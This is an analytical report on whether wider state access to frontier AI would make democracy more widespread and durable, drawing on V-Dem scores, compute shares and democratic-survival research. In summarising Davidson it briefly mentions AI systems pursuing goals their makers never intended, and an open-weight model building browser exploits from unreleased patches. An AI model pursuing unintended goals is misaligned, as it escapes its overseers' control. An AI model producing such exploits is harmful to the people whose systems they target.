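# How a multipolar AI landscape affects the spread and durability of democracy

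## What the question is and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence may change which states hold power and, as a result, how people are governed. At the end of 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Many researchers expect AI to become decisive for economic and military strength, and they disagree about whether that strength should stay with one or two governments or spread to more. Part of the disagreement is about whether more of the world would live under democratic government, and whether those democracies would last longer, if many states held advanced AI.

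Tom Davidson gave a hopeful answer in a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He expects that US companies, running US data centres under US jurisdiction, will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, though he also says it is unclear whether the US or China will get there first. The US might then produce about 99% of world output, leaving other countries of some weight, or middle powers, far behind. Davidson wants them to avoid that, partly because he considers many of the democracies among them "more robust than the US" and thinks democracy could gain if they kept their power. He makes this point in a single sentence and doesn't define "robust" or list the countries he has in mind.

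Davidson argues that middle powers should bargain for access to frontier AI, the most capable models existing at a given time, rather than build it themselves, because he thinks they would find it very hard to catch up. The US needs their chips, chipmaking equipment and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China, so they can demand American models on the terms US companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. Hosting data centres, buying stakes in AI companies and credibly threatening to supply China instead would strengthen their bargaining position. Davidson thinks access alone might keep them prosperous, because AI creates value only in combination with factories, labour, expertise and brands, most of which lie outside the US, and because competition between AI companies may lower prices. As a fallback, he wants middle powers to use their leverage while they have it to insist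 that any American superintelligence refuse to crush other countries. He concedes that a truly binding version would require the US to hand military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might well find insane.

Davidson calls his list of pros and cons a brainstorm. He adds that stronger middle powers would leave the world with no single point of failure and let different countries try different political systems. He suggests that middle powers would want to keep the US democratic and its AI market competitive, that they could press Washington and Beijing to slow reckless development, and that bargaining among many parties tends to favour prosocial norms. His arguments against are that war would be more likely; that extreme competition could lead states to race towards dangerous technology or hand power to AI with goals its makers never intended; that weapons favouring the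 attacker, such as engineered pathogens, would be harder to contain; and that alerting middle powers to superintelligence might bring it sooner.

Davidson's claim about democracy holds only if three assumptions are all true. The first is that middle-power democracies are sturdier than American democracy. The second is that they stay sturdier once they have advanced AI, which could itself weaken them. The third is that the states that gain from a wider distribution of AI are mostly democracies, or at least that the democracies that gain outweigh the autocracies that do.

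### Polarity and the three landscapes

In international relations, polarity is the number of states so powerful that no other state can dictate to them. Applied to AI, it depends on which states are AI-capable, meaning that they build frontier AI themselves or have secure use of it for their economies and armed forces. A country that rents a model does not have secure use of it if a foreign government can switch it off. This risk became concrete in 2026, when the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop held that June, reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch".

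Three landscapes are worth comparing:

- One dominant state. A single government has frontier AI and can dictate to all the others, which depend on it for access. Davidson's default forecast is of this kind, with the US on top. His fallback belongs here too, since it would restrain the dominant state without creating a rival to it.
- A US-China pair. Both have frontier AI and neither can dictate to the other. Everyone else relies on one of them, or plays one off against the other.
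- Many AI-capable states, or a multipolar AI landscape. Three or more states each have enough AI capability that none can dictate to the others. They need not be equals, and some may hold their capability through secure access to models that companies elsewhere have built.

The poles here are states. Writers on AI safety also use "multipolar" for a world with many separate AI systems or many competing developers. That sense is different because three rival companies in California are still subject to one government. The number of poles also doesn't determine what kind of governments they have, so a world with five AI powers could contain five democracies or none.

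### Which countries are middle powers

The term "middle power" has no agreed meaning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars of international relations variously define it by material and military strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions, and how a country's own diplomats describe it. Writers on AI governance have used the term more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the US and China. Schwab and colleagues think this is too narrow because it leaves out countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules in their sample. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has the market, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy AI. They count a developer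 as frontier if it has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law. France and Canada are the boundary cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold.

That definition works for a survey of regulation but badly for a question about the distribution of power. Under it, a country would stop being a middle power on the day one of its companies trained a frontier model, so a multipolar landscape could never include a middle power that builds its own. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, prefer the term "AI bridge powers" for mid-sized economies that could challenge the leaders if they pooled their resources, but that term presupposes their proposal. The older, looser sense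 is more useful: a middle power is a state, such as Japan, Germany, India or the United Arab Emirates, with significant power in the world but far less than the United States or China.

A list like that mixes kinds of government. Japan and Germany are parliamentary democracies, while hereditary rulers govern the Emirates. Davidson says he is thinking particularly of liberal democracies with influence over AI, and names the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the countries now trying to secure their own AI are a more varied group. Stanford FSI finds such projects (national computing clusters, domestic models, legal guarantees of access to foreign models) especially in the EU, the Indo-Pacific and the Gulf, although many lack clear funding and technical expertise. Helping middle powers as a class would therefore also strengthen some autocracies. Whether the multipolar landscape favours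 democracy depends a good deal on which middle powers succeed.

### Spread, durability and the level of democracy

"More democracy" can mean that more countries, people or resources are under democratic government (spread), or that democracies are more likely to remain democracies (durability). Russia's competitive elections after 1991 increased spread by adding a very large country to the democratic total, but by the mid-2000s most observers no longer counted Russia as a democracy.

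How democracy's spread is measured matters more for AI than it usually does. If advanced AI doubled the size of Japan's economy without changing any country's politics, the number of democracies would stay the same, but more of the world's resources would be under democratic control. In Davidson's default forecast, the US comes to produce 99% of world output. Democratic control of nearly all the world's resources would then depend on US democracy surviving, however many other countries kept holding elections. Davidson's argument about democracy may be about resources under democratic control, in which case it could succeed even if no autocracy became a democracy.

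A country's level of democracy is also distinct from its robustness. The level is how democratic the country is at a given moment. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute, scores this from 0 to 1 in its Liberal Democracy Index. Robustness (or durability, when the subject is a single country) is how likely a democracy is to avoid breakdown under stress, or to recover from decline. Breakdown here means the point at which a democracy becomes an autocracy.

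Germany after the First World War had a high level of democracy but little robustness. The constitution of 1919 gave women and men an equal vote, a parliament elected by proportional representation and a long list of civil rights, and few countries of the 1920s could match it on paper. By the end of 1933 Germany was a one-party dictatorship. A country can also go through autocratization, a sustained decline in its level of democracy, and then recover. Anyone who judged it by its falling scores would have thought it more fragile than it was. Davidson's premise is about robustness, so a ranking by level that put Germany and Japan above the United States today would be relevant to it but would not settle it.

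### Who has frontier AI in late 2026

American companies make the leading models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They also saw an impressive improvement in Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The order of the top three depends on the test, but all three companies are American. In a comparison that runs to at least December 2025, Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed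 by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the US and the UK.

Chinese models also matter to third countries because many of them are open-weight. Anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own machines, and no foreign government can then switch it off. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for the overall open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. Raschka adds that the leading laboratories may have reached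 these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be greater.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months for the early part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October. The second figure is probably the better guide to what an army or an intelligence agency would be missing. A model some months behind can still do a lot. In an Epoch AI test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked backwards from security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build attacks on six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. A middle power can have this capability without anyone's permission, but so can everybody else, which is Davidson's worry about technologies that favour the attacker.

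It is uncertain how much open models' lag behind the frontier will matter, and Stanford FSI treats this as a central unknown in national strategies. If a handful of laboratories pull far ahead, the US would gain unprecedented leverage over everyone who needs their models, moving the world towards one dominant state. If open models stay good enough for most purposes, countries could draw on a wider range of suppliers, which would make a multipolar landscape easier to reach. Countries might still want assured access to frontier models for a few demanding uses.

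Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is distributed less evenly than the models themselves. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues put the US share at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The US and Chinese figures match Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters. That count, in which Germany, Japan and France had only marginal roles, covered perhaps 10 to 20% of world capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that the US has 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 and China roughly 10%, even with Chinese-made chips counted. Because the methods differ, the change from 15% to 10% is poor evidence that China has lost ground.

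Counting by owner gives China an even smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute.

On the October 2026 figures, about 18% of compute has gone to countries other than the US and China, which is more than China's own share. These countries do not form a third pole, because dozens of them divide that 18% and American companies own some of the data centres that house it. Five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, again according to Epoch AI. The world of late 2026 resembles a US-China pair, with China some months behind, when judged by its models, but it is much closer to having one dominant state when judged by compute.

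## How democratic the United States and the middle powers are now

In claiming that many middle-power democracies look sturdier than the United States, Davidson assumes that they are already in reasonable health. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is the most convenient way to check this because it scores 179 countries on one scale. The scores depend heavily on expert judgement, so it matters how V-Dem turns that judgement into a number.

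### From expert ratings to a score

V-Dem has more than 4,200 country experts, most of them academics. A specialist on German politics, for example, answers a set of questions every year about Germany's elections and parties. In the statement that accompanied the 2026 dataset, V-Dem's steering committee says that five or more experts usually rate each indicator independently, so that no one person's opinion has undue influence. The indicators are fairly specific, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media, whether officials follow the rules impartially, and how violent the last election was. Most use a scale from 0 to 4.

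One expert's 3 on that scale may be another's 2, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine the ratings instead of simply averaging them. The model treats each rating as an imperfect measure of the country's real condition and estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is. Some experts rate several countries, and some also rate short descriptions of invented countries, which lets the model compare strict raters with lenient ones. For each indicator, the model produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values around it.

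V-Dem then groups the indicators into eight components, each running from 0 to 1. Five of them make up the Electoral Democracy Index: freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections, the right to vote, and whether elected officials actually govern. Half of that index is a weighted average of the five and the other half is their product, so a single very bad component pulls the whole index down. V-Dem averages the remaining three components (constraints from the legislature, constraints from the courts, and civil liberties with equality before the law) to get what it calls the liberal component. The formula in V-Dem's codebook combines the two parts:

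Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E<sup>1.585</sup> + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E<sup>1.585</sup> × L

Here E is the electoral index and L is the liberal component. The exponent lowers middling electoral scores (0.5 becomes 0.33). The last term has the most weight and is large only when a country scores well on both E and L. In 2025 the United States had 0.74 for E and 0.75 for L, which gives 0.575, within rounding of the published 0.57. Singapore's liberal component was slightly higher than the American one, at 0.77, but its electoral index of only 0.43 brought its overall score down to 0.36.

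V-Dem publishes an uncertainty range with every score. Its best estimate for the United States in 2025 is 0.57, with a 68% credibility interval of 0.51 to 0.62. This means that, if V-Dem's model is right, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies in that range. The range is wide enough to make exact ranks unreliable. The US ranked 51st, but it would have ranked around 42nd with a score at the top of its range and around 62nd with a score at the bottom.

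The range widens when experts disagree or when there are few of them, but it can't reveal an error they all share. If every expert on a country became too pessimistic in the same year, the range could be narrow and still be wrong.

V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, back to 1789, so scores from different editions shouldn't be compared. All the V-Dem figures below come from the 2026 edition, which describes countries as of 31 December 2025.

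### The American fall in 2025

The United States scored 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency. The 2025 drop is the largest one-year drop in American history on this index and about three times the size of any other country's that year. Only 36 of V-Dem's 25,464 yearly scores followed a larger drop. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts six countries with larger one-year drops since 2000. Five of them had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president seized power himself.

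The decline was mostly in the checks on the president. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, its lowest level in more than a century. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, and civil liberties with equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84, and freedom of association hardly changed.

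Two indicators, both scored from 0 to 4, account for much of the change in legislative constraints. Between 2023 and 2025, the rating for whether the legislature investigates wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 to 2.3, and the rating for "executive oversight" fell from 3.2 to 1.4. Nord and colleagues attribute both declines to Congress. V-Dem's steering committee, however, describes executive oversight as oversight by bodies other than the legislature. That description fits one of the report's own examples, Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general of at least 17 federal agencies. Congress still did little to assert itself. In 2025 it passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders.

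Elections don't appear in this account because V-Dem's experts rate them only in election years. The 2025 scores for problems such as fraud and intimidation repeat those for the November 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. This limits how far a country's score can fall between national elections. It is one reason the US score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, a smaller drop than on the Liberal Democracy Index.

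The next edition will include the midterm elections of November 2026, and the American score could move either way. Under V-Dem's formulas, a loss of 0.1 on the clean-elections component would lower the score by roughly another 0.04 if everything else stayed the same. That is much less than the country lost in 2025 through its legislature, press and courts, but an election bad enough to matter would probably damage other components too.

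### What other raters have found

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys several hundred colleagues a few times a year and asks them to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings are more current than V-Dem's annual score. The average fell from 67 in November 2024, just before Trump returned to office, to 55 in February 2025 and 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), its most recent survey, reports an average of 60 among 568 experts in July 2026, the highest of Trump's second term and about the same as the lowest of his first.

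These ratings respond to events, sometimes within weeks. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the first experts to answer the winter 2025–26 survey gave an average rating of 60, possibly because the November 2025 off-year elections had been properly contested. Ratings fell after the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the survey's final figure was 58. New events could also undo the July improvement. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform, expected the experts' rating to reach a new low of 51 by the end of 2026, while two AI forecasting systems expected 56.

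Asked in July to pick a description of the American system, 55% of the experts chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on power. Another 41% chose unfair elections with weak checks, which is close to what political scientists call competitive authoritarianism. Almost none thought the checks were strong. The experts also expected the country's rating in 2032 to depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028: 72 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins.

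Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) both rated the United States below many of its allies for 2024. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 84 points out of 100. The EIU gave it 7.85 out of 10 and called it a "flawed democracy", as it had in every edition since 2016. Both scores describe the last year before Trump returned to office, so they serve only as a baseline.

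More recent assessments indicate a decline. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026), a Pew Research Center round-up, reports that most Americans think their democracy used to be a good example to other countries but has stopped being one in recent years. Freedom House's quarterly *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) assessed eight aspects of American democracy for July to October and found one stable, five under pressure and two of serious concern. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, rated American democratic performance the lowest in its 50 years of data.

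With so many raters agreeing, it is safe to say that American democracy is in worse shape than it was in 2024. The raters agree less about whether it is still getting worse. Bright Line Watch's experts saw most of the decline in the first three months of 2025 and a partial recovery since. V-Dem has not yet scored 2026.

### The middle powers beside the United States

The table gives V-Dem's scores for the United States and sixteen middle powers. The trend column shows whether V-Dem considers the change in a country's score between 2015 and 2025 substantial and statistically significant.

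The last column shows the result of a rough test of each country's gap from the US. The entry is "yes" if the gap is more than about twice the two countries' combined standard deviation, and "probably" if it is between one and two times. The test assumes that errors for different countries are independent, which may not be quite true.

| Country | 2025 score | Standard deviation | Trend since 2015 | Gap from US | Larger than the uncertainty? |
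|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.051 | no clear change | +0.23 | yes |
| Australia | 0.79 | 0.050 | no clear change | +0.22 | yes |
| Germany | 0.78 | 0.049 | no clear change | +0.21 | yes |
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 0.049 | no clear change | +0.20 | yes |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 0.056 | up | +0.17 | yes |
| Canada | 0.74 | 0.053 | no clear change | +0.17 | yes |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.051 | no clear change | +0.16 | yes |
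| Taiwan | 0.70 | 0.052 | no clear change | +0.13 | probably |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 0.054 | no clear change | +0.12 | probably |
| Italy | 0.64 | 0.054 | down | +0.07 | no |
| Israel | 0.59 | 0.056 | no clear change | +0.02 | no |
| **United States** | **0.57** | **0.054** | **down** | – | – |
| Singapore | 0.36 | 0.039 | no clear change | −0.21 | yes |
| Indonesia | 0.30 | 0.045 | down | −0.27 | yes |
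| India | 0.26 | 0.034 | down | −0.31 | yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.016 | no clear change | −0.49 | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 0.013 | no clear change | −0.52 | yes |

Seven of the sixteen are clearly more democratic than the United States on this measure, and Taiwan and the United Kingdom very probably are. Italy and Israel are too close to the United States to rank above or below it. The other five are clearly less democratic. Davidson's own list (the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) comes almost entirely from the top of the table, so he is right about how democratic the countries he has in mind are. But not all of Europe fits, since Slovakia and Greece have the same score as the United States, and Hungary, at 0.32, is far below it.

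The wider group of middle powers spans nearly the whole scale, so an average would not describe any actual country. How democratic the group appears depends heavily on whether India is counted as a democracy, as it usually has been in diplomacy. V-Dem's experts have recorded a decline there since 2008, especially in press freedom and the treatment of critics, and India's score is now less than half that of the United States. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but lacks enough of the freedoms needed to make them fair.

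The United States fell behind the middle powers only recently. In 2023 it scored 0.79, the same as Australia now and slightly higher than Germany now. Davidson's premise would have been hard to defend three years ago as a claim about levels of democracy. It holds today because the US score fell; among the sixteen, only South Korea has clearly improved since 2015. The lead opened in two years and could also close quickly, or some of the middle powers could lose it by declining too.

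Some middle powers may be starting to become less democratic. Nord and colleagues newly list the UK and Italy as autocratizing, alongside the United States. A country joins that list when small yearly declines in its Electoral Democracy Index add up to more than 0.1. In Britain the main cause is a decline in freedom of expression and the media, which V-Dem's experts rate at its lowest in decades. The table shows no clear change for Britain because it uses the broader liberal index and a fixed ten-year comparison. Both results come from the same data, and the choice between them is partly subjective.

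V-Dem's categories are an even less reliable guide than its trends to which countries are more democratic. News coverage of the 2026 report emphasized that the United States had lost its status as a "liberal democracy" after more than 50 years. It is now an "electoral democracy", but so is Canada, with a score of 0.74, while Italy counts as a liberal democracy with 0.64. The categories depend on thresholds for particular components, so countries with similar scores can fall into different categories. V-Dem also marks the American classification as uncertain and says the country might still be a liberal democracy.

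Bright Line Watch's experts have rated a few foreign countries on their 0 to 100 scale, which partially checks the comparison. They gave Canada 88, the UK 83, Poland 63 and the United States 60. V-Dem ranks these four countries in the same order, with Poland at 0.64. The experts also gave Mexico 60, level with the United States, whereas V-Dem gives it 0.22 and now classifies it as an autocracy. The two scales aren't equivalent, but such a large disagreement about a large, well-studied country suggests treating the lower half of the table with more caution than the stated uncertainty implies.

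### Whether the experts can be trusted

All these ratings rely at least partly on expert judgement, and some political scientists doubt that the experts' standards have stayed the same. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Andrew Little and Anne Meng, 2024) supports this doubt with indicators that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders get around term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. Averaged across the world, these indicators showed little sign of democratic decline over the previous decade, although expert-coded indices had fallen.

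Little and Meng considered two explanations. Leaders might have turned to subtler methods that only a knowledgeable observer would notice, or the observers might have become more pessimistic, perhaps because constant news about democratic decline led them to lower their ratings for faults they would once have overlooked. Little and Meng could not rule out the first explanation but thought the evidence didn't justify it.

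Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied the same year that choosing and coding "objective" indicators also takes judgement, and that such indicators cover only part of what democracy means. For example, Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023 after eight years in which V-Dem's experts had recorded a decline in democracy. An indicator based on ruling-party defeats would count that loss as a sign of democratic health and miss most of what happened before it.

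V-Dem's latest data bear on the argument but don't settle it. In a commentary in the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, including Knutsen, break the global trend into its parts. Voting rights have not declined, and neither has the quality of elections in countries that still hold them. Freedom of expression and freedom of association have declined, and more recently a run of coups has lowered the score for rule by elected officials. If experts had simply become more pessimistic about everything, their ratings of election quality should have fallen too.

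V-Dem's experts and Little and Meng's counts roughly agree on elections. The remaining dispute is mostly about freedom of expression and association. A sceptic can fairly argue that ratings in these areas depend most on judgement, so a change in the experts' mood would show up there first. It would be much less likely to lead them to record a coup that never happened.

The principal investigators stand behind the data but also find some of the annual report's conclusions "overstated and lacking in nuance". Nord and colleagues emphasise averages weighted by population and conclude that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. They count 44 countries as autocratizing and 18 as democratizing. The investigators regard the boundaries between regime types and the start and end dates of "episodes" as largely arbitrary. They prefer to count each country equally, which gives an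 average liberal democracy score of 0.374 in 2024 and 0.372 in 2025. They found no statistically significant change in 175 of the 179 countries.

V-Dem's steering committee is similarly calm, observing that most countries are about as democratic as they were ten years ago. That is compatible with a real decline, since 48 countries fell substantially on the liberal index over the same decade, while 15 rose and 116 stayed roughly the same. The decline looks worse when countries are weighted by population, because India and the United States are among the 48.

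This dispute does not extend to the United States. The principal investigators call its decline "the big story" of the year, and the steering committee's account of it essentially matches the annual report's. General pessimism among experts would also have little effect on the comparison in the table above, since it would lower Germany's score along with America's. The comparison would be misleading only if the experts on the United States had become much harsher than those on other countries.

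That worry has some basis, since most of V-Dem's experts have doctorates and in 2025 the Trump administration was withholding federal money from universities. Bright Line Watch's experts are political scientists too, so their agreement with V-Dem is weaker confirmation than it looks. In past surveys they also overestimated how often bad events would happen, and Bright Line Watch now adjusts their forecasts to correct for this. But those were predictions, and the experts rate the current state of American democracy higher than the public does. In July 2026 the public rated it at 52, eight points below the experts. Among the experts, 81% thought that American elections were mostly or fully free of fraud and manipulation, compared with 62% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans.

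If V-Dem's experts made the American decline of 2025 look twice as large as it was, an accurate score for the United States would be about 0.66, roughly level with Italy and slightly behind the UK, Taiwan and Japan. France, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands would still be more than 0.10 ahead.

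## Why some democracies survive and recover

To judge whether the middle-power democracies are more robust than the American one, we need to know which features have been associated with democratic survival in the past and how countries have coped when someone in power tried to get around the rules. Current scores can't show which are more robust.

### What has predicted survival

Wealth has the longest record as a predictor of whether a democracy will survive. Adam Przeworski, Fernando Limongi and their co-authors used data on 135 countries from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how long a democracy could expect to last at each level of income. Below $1,000 a head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices, it could expect to last about eight years. This rose to 16 years between $1,000 and $2,000, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and about a century between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy in their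 data ended at an income above $6,055, the level of Argentina in 1975, the year before its army took power. That is very roughly $18,000 at today's prices. Japan, South Korea and the rich European countries are far above that level, while India is still below it. Przeworski's explanation is that people in a rich country have a lot to lose from a fight over power, so those who lose an election would rather wait for the next one.

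Later studies mostly agree. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao studied the years 1920 to 2019 in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) and concluded that economic development still sustains competition between parties, and that democracies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had been in less danger than many commentators suggested. Daniel Treisman took a similar view in 2023. *Global Challenges to Democracy* summarizes this work as suggesting that democracies break down largely in less developed countries.

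Yascha Mounk objected in *The Danger Is Real* (2022) that it was too early to count Hungary and the United States as democracies that had declined and survived. Brownlee and Miao replied in *A Quiet Consensus* that they still thought breakdown unlikely in developed countries, but they conceded that they had underestimated how much decline can harm human rights even when democracy survives. *Global Challenges to Democracy* also lists Steven Levitsky among the optimists of 2023, but Nord and colleagues report that he now considers the American government some type of authoritarian regime.

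Whether Hungary is a counterexample to Przeworski's income threshold depends on the definition of breakdown. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, when its income was well above the threshold, so by V-Dem's standard the threshold has failed. Przeworski's team used a narrower test, which was whether a government holds contested elections and leaves office when it loses one. Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election and left office, so by that test Hungary never stopped being a democracy and the threshold still holds. V-Dem's standard suits Davidson's purposes better, because a country whose government controls most of the media for years is a poor safeguard for democracy elsewhere, even if voters eventually remove that government.

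Presidential democracies tend to break down sooner than parliamentary ones. In Przeworski's data, they could expect to last around 20 years, compared with around 70 for parliamentary democracies. Juan Linz argued that presidents and legislatures can both claim a mandate from the voters, which invites deadlock, and that only one side can win the presidency. José Antonio Cheibub later argued that much of the gap exists because presidential systems were more common in countries where the army had ruled before, and an army that has taken power once is more likely to do so again. The difference between the two systems may matter even less when elected leaders themselves weaken democracy, as in Hungary and India, which are both parliamentary. A prime minister with a large, loyal majority faces fewer obstacles than most presidents do.

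Polarization is a more recent addition to the list of factors linked to democratic survival. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein) uses V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and finds that polarization destabilizes democracies more than autocracies. It also tends to rise before a democracy collapses and to fall after a country democratizes. This timing suggests that polarization is a cause, but leaders who want to weaken democracy often stir up hostility between parties first, so it could equally be an early symptom of democratic decline.

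Growing inequality may lie behind polarization. Susan Stokes (2026), in *为什么民选领导人颠覆民主*, the Chinese edition of an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that globalization, party realignment and especially growing inequality have given would-be autocrats an opportunity. The beneficiaries have been right-wing nationalists in rich democracies and left-wing populists in poorer ones. If she is right, the United States is more exposed than its allies, since it has the most unequal incomes in the G7.

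### Resisting decline, then resisting breakdown

Much of the older research recorded only whether a democracy ended in a given year. That treats Switzerland, which has had no serious decline, the same as a country that declined for several years and recovered just in time. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, split survival into two stages. A democracy can prevent a decline from starting (onset resilience) or, if that fails, stop the decline before becoming an autocracy (breakdown resilience).

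The analysis covers 1900 to 2019 and uses V-Dem's rule that a country is autocratizing if its score on the Electoral Democracy Index falls by a total of at least 0.10. A decline ends when the score has stopped falling for about five years or has clearly started to rise again. A breakdown generally counts only once the new autocracy has held an election or lasted five years.

Few democracies start to decline in any one year. The data contain 4,374 years in which a democracy could have started to decline, and in 4,278 of them (98%) it did not. But the risk since 1993 has been about 2.7% a year, and at that rate roughly four in ten democracies would start to decline within 20 years. *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, a V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg from January 2025, similarly found that 54% of democracies had gone without a decline since 1994.

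Once a decline had begun, the odds of survival were much worse. Of the 84 declines that had finished by the end of 2019, only 19 (23%) stopped short of breakdown. The rate was almost the same before and after the end of the Cold War. In the later V-Dem brief, which uses revised data, 41 of the 49 finished declines since 1994 ended in breakdown. According to Nord and colleagues, 15 of the 28 democracies still declining at the end of 2025 had already become autocracies, and eight of the other 13 had joined the list only in the past two years.

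These figures make decline look more likely to end democracy than it would be in a country such as the United States. A country that starts at 0.55 on the electoral index and loses 0.10 falls below 0.5, the minimum V-Dem requires of a democracy. The United States started at 0.84, so it could lose the same amount and still be far above that minimum. Many of the countries in the data were also poor or had become democratic only recently. A high starting level provides some protection, although a country can lose that protection quickly.

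Boese and colleagues then tested which features went with success at each stage:

- Courts that could constrain the government helped at both stages.
- Long experience of democracy also helped at both. The measure is a running total of past democracy scores, so it rewards both age and quality.
- Higher income went with a lower risk of starting to decline, but made no detectable difference afterwards.
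- Democratic neighbours seemed to help only after a decline had begun.
- An earlier decline made another one more likely.
- Constraints from the legislature made no clear difference at either stage.

The results for income and neighbours are statistically weak, and the second stage uses only 352 country-years. Boese and colleagues don't claim that their results are causal. The finding on courts is the most convincing because it held up when they changed the thresholds and the other variables, and because they measured each court system a year before the outcome. But a leader who is close to breaking a democracy has usually already begun attacking the judges, so weak courts may partly be a sign of how far the attack has gone.

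The finding on income changes how Przeworski's threshold can be used. Wealth seems to keep would-be autocrats out of power, or to discourage people from supporting them, but it may do little to stop one already in office.

### Whether recoveries last

A democracy that breaks down may recover. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman 2025) treats recovery as a separate problem from prevention and resistance. Two studies published in 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions about recovery.

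The optimistic study measured how often a decline in democracy since 1900 was followed by a rise within five years. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the paper, found a rise in 48% of all cases and in 70% of those from the last 30 years. The 2025 published version raised these figures to 52% and 73%. In the early version, 93% of the reversals returned the country to its previous level of democracy or higher. The reversal usually came about five years after the decline began, or roughly one term of office.

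The 73% can mislead because it includes declines in countries that were already autocracies. A dictatorship that becomes harsher and then returns to its usual level counts as a reversal. In the early version, 44 of the 98 reversals started in democracies, and 39 of those democracies broke down before they recovered. The V-Dem brief has a more useful figure for countries that start out democratic. Since 1994, 54% of those that broke down became democracies again soon afterwards, or about 22 of the 41 it counts. Another eight declining democracies avoided breakdown, so roughly 30 of 49 either survived or recovered quickly.

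Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied how long recoveries lasted in countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. They counted a recovery as lasting if the electoral index did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 met that standard, but nearly 90% of those since then have not. The only two recent recoveries that met it were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

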